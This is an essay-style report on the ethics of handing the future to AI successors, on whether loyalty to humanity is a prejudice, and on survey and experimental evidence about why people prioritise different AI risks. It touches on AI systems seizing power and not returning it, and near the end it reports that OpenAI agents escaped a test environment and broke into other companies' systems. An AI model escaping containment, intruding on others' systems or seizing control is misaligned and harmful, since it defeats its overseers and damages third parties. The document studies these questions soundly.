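Delay can be valuable even to someone who accepts that v might just as well be above 1 as below it. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worth nothing or twice as much as a human one. On average it is worth 1, so there seems to be nothing to choose between the two. But humans who stay in charge can study the question first and hand over control only if the AI future would be the good one. That policy is worth

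0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5.

Christiano prefers aligned AI even to an unaligned system that is probably good, mainly because an AI system that had seized power would be unlikely to hand it back if things went badly. Research that lets developers choose an AI system's aims would improve the future even if AI inherited it.

The extra half depends on people learning something reliable and then acting on it. If they would refuse the handover no matter what they learned, the value falls back to 1. Barnett's charge of species preference applies to someone who would refuse regardless of the evidence, but not to someone who wants time to gather it. The calculation also leaves out existing people who would die during the wait, and it doesn't determine how long to study.

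### When a replacement would be good

Christiano calls an AI system a good successor if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a 10 per cent chance of extinction and a 90 per cent chance of aligned AI. If extinction has zero value, a future controlled by such a system must be worth more than 90 per cent as much as one with aligned AI. He guessed, with little confidence, that unaligned AI would on average recover about 25 per cent of the value lost by failing to build aligned AI. He could imagine further thought lowering that estimate to zero or raising it above 90 per cent.

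He thinks at least some unaligned systems would meet his standard, and argues for this by extending the golden rule. Suppose developers simulated evolution until it produced a civilisation slightly less advanced than ours, then told its members about the real world and gave them control of it. If every civilisation did this instead of running a 10 per cent risk of extinction, they would in effect be swapping planets. Selfish civilisations would take a new planet without giving up their own, so before handing over control the developers would have to test whether the simulated people would make the same offer to others. A civilisation that passed would have arisen much as we did and would treat strangers as we had treated it, so it is hard to see why its members should matter less than we do.

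Christiano admits that the plan is insane and hideously impractical. It helps identify two features that might make a successor acceptable, an origin like ours and a willingness to do for others what we did for it. Companies do not train AI systems by anything like this process, so the plan gives little reassurance about the systems they are likely to build. Christiano also warns against judging AI systems by appearances, because developers will be able to make them seem more sympathetic than any human. Anyone who doubted that such a system deserved the universe would then look like a monster. He accepts that we also risk the opposite mistake of being cruel to AI systems that do deserve sympathy.

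### Williams on loyalty to humanity

The doctor might consider all this and still want humans to inherit the future simply because they are human. Bernard Williams thought she would have nothing to apologise for. In "The Human Prejudice", a lecture from near the end of his life, he rejected critics' comparison of this attitude to racism. He described their mistake as "an attempt to project human attitudes onto the universe", as quoted in the University of Oregon's *The Human Prejudice*.

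Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, sets out and defends Williams's argument. Williams thinks that humans matter more to us, but not from the point of view of the universe, because he thinks there is no such point of view. Critics often want to replace "human" with a property such as rationality or the ability to suffer. If that property counts because we care about it, being human counts for the same reason. If the property is supposed to be better in itself, Williams suspects the critics of still believing that things can matter from the point of view of the universe.

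A set of teaching notes, *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, contains a good reply. Humans can also judge that humans are not more important without appealing to a cosmic viewpoint. Rejecting that viewpoint therefore helps neither side, and we still have to decide which group loyalties are acceptable.

A white supremacist could likewise say that white people matter more to him and that this needs no justification from the point of view of the universe. Williams answers that the two attitudes have worked differently in practice. Racists have usually either given no reason for discriminating or given false ones, such as claims about intelligence. People openly give "it's a human being" as a reason, and it does not rest on a hidden falsehood. Williams concedes that this does not prove it isn't a prejudice. The philosopher Julian Savulescu objects that racists could drop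 their false claims and simply favour their own race. Grau replies that Williams was describing how these attitudes actually operate, not how they might. But a racist who openly gave no further reason would be no less wrong, so openness cannot be what makes loyalty to humanity acceptable.

Williams had another answer, which applies to animals but perhaps not to AI. According to *Finding humanity in movie aliens* (The Daily Princetonian, 2002), he pointed out that members of oppressed races have spoken up for their own rights, whereas nobody expects animals to do so. The only question about animals is how we should treat them. AI systems can already produce arguments on their own behalf. If some of them one day mean what they say, this difference between racism and loyalty to humanity will disappear.

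Williams's strongest answer is a story about aliens who are wiser and kinder than we are, and who conclude that the world would be better without some of our peculiarities, or without us. According to Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), he thought the only question left to ask then was "Which side are you on?" Peter Singer replied that he would be on the side that does what is right, even if, in some fantastic case, a fair judge found that removing our species was the only way to prevent much greater misery. Savulescu thought people could resist out of self-interest even if morality favoured the aliens, but as Grau says, this reply changes the subject.

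Williams compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb or dominate it. A minority that defends itself this way is not racist, though it would be if it used its identity to justify dominating somebody else. On this reading, loyalty to humanity permits the doctor to oppose a takeover, even by AI systems with better lives than ours, but not to mistreat those systems. It gives her at most a weak reason to prevent them from ever existing on some other planet.

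### Who counts as one of us

Loyalty to humanity may also include more than one biological species. Savulescu imagined discovering that half the people around us are made of silicon instead of carbon. We would hardly care, and he took this to show that species is morally irrelevant. Grau concludes instead that "human", in the sense that matters to us, was never a term about chemistry, and that our silicon neighbours would count as human. Williams ends his summary of his lecture by recommending that we argue from what we care about and consider "who might belong with 'us'". An AI system might eventually belong if it had grown up in a family and shared its jokes and griefs, but perhaps not if it had only read about families.

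The economist Robin Hanson goes further in Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023). He defines our genes as whatever parts of us code for our own and our descendants' behaviour, which have included much besides DNA for at least ten thousand years. On this definition, AI systems are literally our descendants, and he argues that natural selection does not favour instincts that turn us against descendants for being strange. But what selection favours is a poor guide to what we have reason to do. The doctor's love for her daughter also does not transfer to whatever replaces the girl. A violent takeover would kill her daughter, and the doctor can object to that without holding any view about species.

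### Which safety aims follow

The different concerns support different aims for AI safety work.

| What someone cares about | Keeping people alive | Keeping humans in charge | Giving successors good lives and good aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Themselves, their family or everyone now alive | Yes | Only as a means to safety | Only for AI systems that already exist and have interests |
| Humanity as such | Yes | Yes | Mainly for successors who count as part of humanity |
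| Good lives, whoever lives them | Yes | As a means, while people learn more | Yes |

Barnett's earlier essay, *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, compared similar outlooks and found that only the one attached to the human species clearly favoured a long delay. He underrates the impartial case for delay, because learning more before an irreversible choice is valuable whether or not one prefers humans. But that case would weaken as the evidence came in, unlike one based on loyalty to humanity.

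People with impartial concern also have reason to fund work that others might neglect. *AI alignment shouldn't be conflated with AI moral achievement* stresses that getting AI to do what people want is different from getting it to bring about a good outcome, since a perfectly obedient system could serve a cruel owner. *AI things that are perhaps as important as human-controlled AI* suggests trying to ensure that AI systems have better values, or at least not terrible ones, even if they escape human control. That work wouldn't help the doctor or her daughter if the systems killed everyone, but it could affect how the following billions of years turned out.

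Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that if we create AI systems that deserve moral consideration, it will be extremely difficult to avoid both endangering humanity and mistreating those systems. Confining a system, rewriting its wishes and switching it off when it misbehaves are sensible precautions with a dangerous machine, but they would seriously wrong many beings that could suffer. We could avoid the conflict for a while by not building systems that might deserve moral consideration until we know how to tell which ones do. The doctor could support this out of loyalty to humanity or impartial concern, though it might delay the medicine that existing people are waiting for.

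## Whether moral outlook explains which AI risks people put first

Two of the doctor's colleagues disagree about which dangers of AI governments should deal with first. One says extinction, and the other says harms that people already suffer, such as biased software and faked videos. If the first colleague expects AI to kill everyone within ten years, concern for his own life is reason enough to put extinction first, so his choice doesn't show that he cares more about future generations.

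### Four explanations

People might rank AI risks differently because of how widely their concern extends, how likely and how near they believe a catastrophe is, their professional or political identity, or what they personally stand to gain or lose. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of rankings.

| Explanation | What the data should show if it is right |
|---|---|
| Scope of concern | People who accept the same probabilities still rank risks differently, especially when a measure is costly for people now alive or pays off only after their deaths |
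| Beliefs | People who come to think a catastrophe likelier or nearer move it up their list, whoever they care about |
| Identity | Priorities follow a person's field, employer or party, and change with who proposes a measure |
| Personal stakes | Among people with the same beliefs and scope, priorities vary with age, health, status and shares in AI companies |

One factor can also affect people's priorities by influencing another. Someone who owns shares in an AI company, for example, may find it easier to believe that the risk is small. Her beliefs would then predict her priorities very well, even though owning the shares had shaped those beliefs.

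### What experts dispute when they argue about AI

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, studied what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI in episodes released between April 2018 and March 2026. They used language models to take the guests' arguments apart:

1. Two models, DeepSeek and Claude, separately extracted each guest's conclusions and the premises behind them, including premises the guest had left unstated. A third model, GPT-4.1, merged the results.
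2. The models labelled every premise as a definition, a claim about current facts, a forecast, a claim about causes or a value judgement.
3. On three topics, they paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker and checked whether one person could hold both.
4. Where nobody could, they looked for the premises that clashed. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear once a root disagreement was settled.

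Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196 of them. The models found 7,526 conflicting pairs on existential risk. The table gives the average share of root disagreements that were about causes, forecasts, current facts and values. For the debate about human relationships, the figure for values is a share of all disagreements, not only root disagreements.

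| Disagreements about | Existential risk | Jobs | Human relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

Experts who argue about existential risk disagree mainly about how AI works and what will happen, rather than about what is good. The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects capabilities to grow gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, while Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system and that there would be no second chance after a failure. Values matter more in the debate about AI companions. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman does not deny that such companions make people less lonely, but he doubts that comfort from an artificial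 partner is the good that people were looking for. Because that debate was small, however, the larger share of disagreement over values could be due to chance.

Koçak and colleagues say that the models also reconstructed unstated premises, and that 42.5 per cent of the value judgements they counted were unstated. This is their reply to the concern that the models might have missed speakers' values, which speakers often take for granted.

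A more important limitation here is that a man who fears only for his own life, a mother who fears for her daughter and a longtermist who counts 10^14 future people can all call extinction unacceptable. Their values would look the same until someone asked how much they would give up to prevent it. Koçak and colleagues also compared optimists with pessimists about the same risk, not people who put different risks first. Their results are good evidence that beliefs explain who expects a catastrophe, but much weaker evidence about why people with the same expectations set different priorities.

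### Who cares about distant generations

Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2025) measured scope of concern directly in eight studies of 6,866 Americans recruited online. Participants rated statements such as "Positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time". In the later studies, they rated the statements separately for generations living up to a million years from now. Most people were less concerned the further in the future a generation lived, but about 20 per cent kept a high level of concern throughout. Using an earlier scale, Syropoulos, Law and colleagues (2024) had estimated this share at roughly 25 per cent.

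People with this impartial concern did more for the future, though the differences were modest. In a study, 1,197 people could do a tedious number-searching task to earn 10 to 30 cents a page for a fund that tries to protect humanity's long-term future. Those with impartial concern completed 3.25 pages on average, compared with 2.08 for the others, a difference of a third of a standard deviation.

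Syropoulos and colleagues asked 791 people to each divide a fixed total of 100 points of moral concern. Even impartial people gave most of their points to those close to them.

| Points given to | People with impartial concern | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Family, friends and others close to them | 61.0 | 70.0 |
| Future generations | 8.4 | 4.3 |

The impartial group gave future generations twice as many points as the others did, but gave people close to them seven times as many points as they gave future generations. Someone can sincerely agree with longtermist statements and still live much as the doctor does. In another of the studies, 63 per cent of 1,535 people called themselves longtermists after reading a short description, so we can learn little from the label alone about what anyone would sacrifice.

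People who care about distant generations also tend to care more about other people and their own future. *Caring for present and future generations alike* (Syropoulos, Law and Young, 2024) reports that, across six studies of 4,032 people, longtermists valued present generations, members of other groups and nature more than the general population did. In the study of 1,535 people, those with impartial concern felt closer to their future selves by 0.4 of a standard deviation.

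In a study of 903 people, Syropoulos and colleagues compared concern for future generations with fear of several causes of extinction. The correlations were 0.41 to 0.50 for climate change, about 0.25 for nuclear war and pandemics, and below 0.2 for asteroids. A correlation of 0.25 means that one attitude accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other. The correlation may be highest for climate change partly because Americans' views on it follow party lines. The researchers also asked about artificial general intelligence, but the main text gives no correlation for it and so doesn't show whether people who care more about future generations also fear AI more. A purely longtermist ranking of these risks would look different, because on Greaves and MacAskill's figures AI safety work does far more for the long-run future than asteroid detection or pandemic prevention.

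### What researchers and effective altruists put first

Effective altruists try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, and many philosophers who defend longtermism belong to their movement. In 2024, about 250 effective altruists and 125 AI alignment researchers answered matching surveys about their values and priorities. The effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than reducing AI risk. About a quarter of them agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus, though the group had predicted that more than 40 per cent would.

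Both groups attached little importance to tradition. The effective altruists scored higher on compassion, and the alignment researchers scored higher on liberty. More than 60 per cent of the alignment researchers supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, and their liberty scores were the best single predictor of whether they did. Moral outlook therefore seems to matter somewhat, but liberty scores don't measure scope of concern. Self-interest could also explain the researchers' support, because most of them were under 30 and young people gain most from waiting in the example based on Bostrom's timing model.

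These surveys cannot distinguish between the explanations, because nobody asked the effective altruists whether they saw AI as a danger to people now alive or mainly to later generations. Respondents volunteered after seeing posts online, so they may not have been typical. Views may also have changed since 2024, when most of the alignment researchers did not expect artificial general intelligence within five years.

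*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a more recent survey in which 272 experts each chose, from a list of 24 risks, the three that worried them most for the years 2025 to 2030. The most common choices were weapons and cyberattacks (26.8 per cent), the centralisation of power (23.5 per cent) and disinformation (22.1 per cent). If everyone had chosen at random, each risk would have received 12.5 per cent, so even the top choice received only about twice that share. The experts disagreed this much about a five-year period, over which differing views on the value of distant generations should matter least.

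*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports that 78 per cent of the AI experts surveyed thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and that the least concerned were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety. Learning those ideas may make people worry, but people who already worry are also more likely to read about AI safety, and those who work in the field have colleagues who share the worry. The pattern therefore fits both the belief and the identity explanations.

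*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, among 89 people at a Harvard event, the average estimate of existential risk from AI rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and agreement that this risk should be a global priority also rose. The audience was far from typical, since more than half had put the risk at 40 per cent or higher before anyone spoke. A speaker could also have changed both answers without either change causing the other.

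*Public opinion and the rise of digital minds* reports a nationally representative survey of Americans from 2023. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support slowing or banning advanced systems, as were people who trusted the government. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support these measures. Trust in institutions is partly a belief about how they will behave and partly a matter of political identity.

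Evidence about personal stakes is thinner. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups, tested messages and found that public concern rises when people hear about nearby harms such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. Stories of extinction had not produced lasting support. This is consistent with people caring most about their own lives, but they may also find job losses easier to believe than extinction.

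### Whether fear of extinction crowds out present harms

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one version of the complaint, in which such talk increases hype and investment in AI, which draws attention away from present harms. A simpler explanation for the investment is that ChatGPT impressed people, which attracted money and also made more people worry about existential risk.

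*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on how headlines about AI affect people's views of it. The experiments ran between February and June 2024, mostly in the United States, with 1,500 British participants in the second. Some participants read five headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely and how serious those outcomes would be.

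| Effect of reading existential-risk headlines | Earlier experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Seriousness of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

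The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was only one hint that they distracted people from immediate harms. Participants in the second experiment rated immediate harms 0.42 points less serious, but the effect did not recur in the larger third experiment. Whichever headlines they read, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. Significance levels are adjusted for the large number of tests.

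This is good evidence against the idea that a reader who starts to fear extinction stops caring about biased software. But participants rated each risk separately, so they could worry about both without choosing between them, whereas a regulator with ten inspectors has to divide them between the two risks. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments don't show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

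In experiments, Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) found that appeals on behalf of future generations increased people's concern for them. When participants had a fixed amount of concern to divide, they gave more to future generations by giving less to members of their own group. If budgets work the same way, spending more on future generations might take less from the victims of biased software than from people's families and compatriots, but nobody has shown that budgets work this way.

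### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. A copy of the signature list from that day has 1,134 entries, some of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). By the next day the total had passed 1,200 (Nolan, 2026). Dario Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

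The signers wanted "the option to buy time to address emerging risks" (quoted in Reece 2026) and to improve security and oversight. Anyone who fears a catastrophe within their lifetime could agree, whether for their own sake, their children's or that of people not yet born. In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026) says he signed simply because he agreed with the statement, and that he believes everyone he knows who signed is sincere. This partly answers critics who suspect the signers of advertising their products or wanting rules that keep out competitors, but it doesn't show for whose sake the signers want a safer world.

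Signers with equity in AI companies could still have been acting in their own interest. Suppose an employee has shares worth 2 million dollars and a slowdown would cut their value by a tenth. If she values her life at 10 million dollars, self-interest favours the slowdown only if it lowers her own risk of death by more than two percentage points. If she values her daughter's life equally and the slowdown protects them both equally, the threshold falls to one point. An employee with large holdings and a low estimate of the risk would have a selfish reason to oppose a slowdown.

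However, the statement did not commit anyone to slowing down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. A single signature also hardly changes the chance of a slowdown, so it costs the signer almost nothing in expected share value. If rules kept out competitors, her shares might even gain value. Owning equity could therefore explain signing as easily as refusing, and a list of signers does not show what they own, how old they are or whether they have children.

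The timing fits the belief explanation better. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that this shook Sam Altman, the company's head, who later said developers might have to slow down to give society time to adapt. The signers' concern for future generations is unlikely to have grown much in a week, but their estimates of the danger may well have. But Anthropic had warned in June that the world lacked the tools to slow AI down, so some signers probably held this view already.

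Employers also influence who signs. OpenAI's endorsement of the letter, which thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, made signing easier for its staff. To learn more about motives, researchers would have to compare signers with colleagues who had similar jobs, ages and shareholdings but did not sign.

### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

State lawmakers behind three AI safety laws have also backed coordination. In a September 2026 letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), they urged the companies to agree immediately on a common pace. A lawmaker who answers to today's voters, a young engineer who hopes for a long life and a longtermist can all support such an agreement if they think the danger is large and near. In Jones's spending model, even a purely selfish society would spend a lot on safety if the risk were high enough.

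People who put existing people first and people who put humanity's survival first start to disagree when a safety measure has drawbacks. In the timing example, the best delay for the average existing person was under ten years, while the best for humanity's survival was almost forty. Supporters of a two-year slowdown might therefore disagree about extending it into a third year or a tenth, even if they had never disagreed about the risk.

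People with different moral outlooks also disagree about small risks of extinction. Suppose a government can spend money either on reducing extinction risk or on saving 100,000 people alive today.

| Cut in extinction risk | Expected lives saved among people now alive | Expected lives saved if 10^14 people are to come |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 100 billion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 100 million |
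| 1 in a trillion | 0.008 | 100 |

If the money cuts the risk by 1 in 1,000, spending it on reducing the risk does more good than saving the 100,000 people, under either scope of concern. If it cuts the risk by 1 in a trillion, saving the 100,000 people does more good under either scope. In this case, scope changes the answer only for cuts between 1 in 80,000 and 1 in a billion. If one person believes the figure in the top row and another believes the figure in the bottom row, they will disagree about how to spend the money whatever their scope.

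Concern about present harms is not confined to one outlook either. Someone who counts only people now alive but thinks AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing them all expects 800 million deaths, enough to put extinction first. A longtermist could care a great deal about surveillance today if he thought it might help a dictator take power permanently. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly a thousand employees of the two companies have signed a letter against loosening limits on military uses of AI. The issues include domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is not known how many of them also signed "Pacing the Frontier". A longtermist would still tend to give lowest priority to harms that are serious now but have no lasting effect, such as a biased hiring program that a company will replace in two years.

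### Separating values from beliefs

A good study would recruit people who put different risks first, including alignment researchers, researchers who study AI's present harms and members of the public. It would record their ages, health, children, politics and shareholdings. To measure their scope of concern, it would ask them to divide a fixed number of points instead of asking whether they agree with statements, since agreeing is too easy. Each person would first estimate the risks and split a budget between preventing extinction and reducing present harms.

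The researchers would then ask everyone to split the budget again on assumptions chosen at random:

- the chance of catastrophe is 0.1, 5 or 20 per cent;
- the catastrophe kills everyone in ten years, or begins a slow decline in 200 years that harms nobody now alive;
- the proposal comes from an AI company, a civil rights group or a government;
- the respondent would or would not live to receive new medicines that the measure delays.

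As an invented example, suppose alignment researchers at first allocate 60 per cent of the budget to preventing extinction, and researchers on present harms allocate 20 per cent. If the gap shrinks from 40 points to 10 when both groups assume a 5 per cent risk in ten years, differing beliefs about the risk probably account for most of it. If the gap widens again when the victims live 200 years from now, and people's scope of concern predicts who cuts that share of the budget, values also contribute to it. A change that depends on who made the proposal would point to identity, and one that depends on whether the respondent gets the medicine would point to self-interest.

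People may refuse to accept a probability they find absurd, so the researchers should also give some participants real evidence about the risk and see whether their priorities change with their estimates. The researchers cannot randomly assign scope of concern in the same way, but Law and colleagues showed that appeals on behalf of future generations can widen it. An experiment could test whether people who hear such an appeal give more of the budget to preventing extinction without changing their estimate of the risk.
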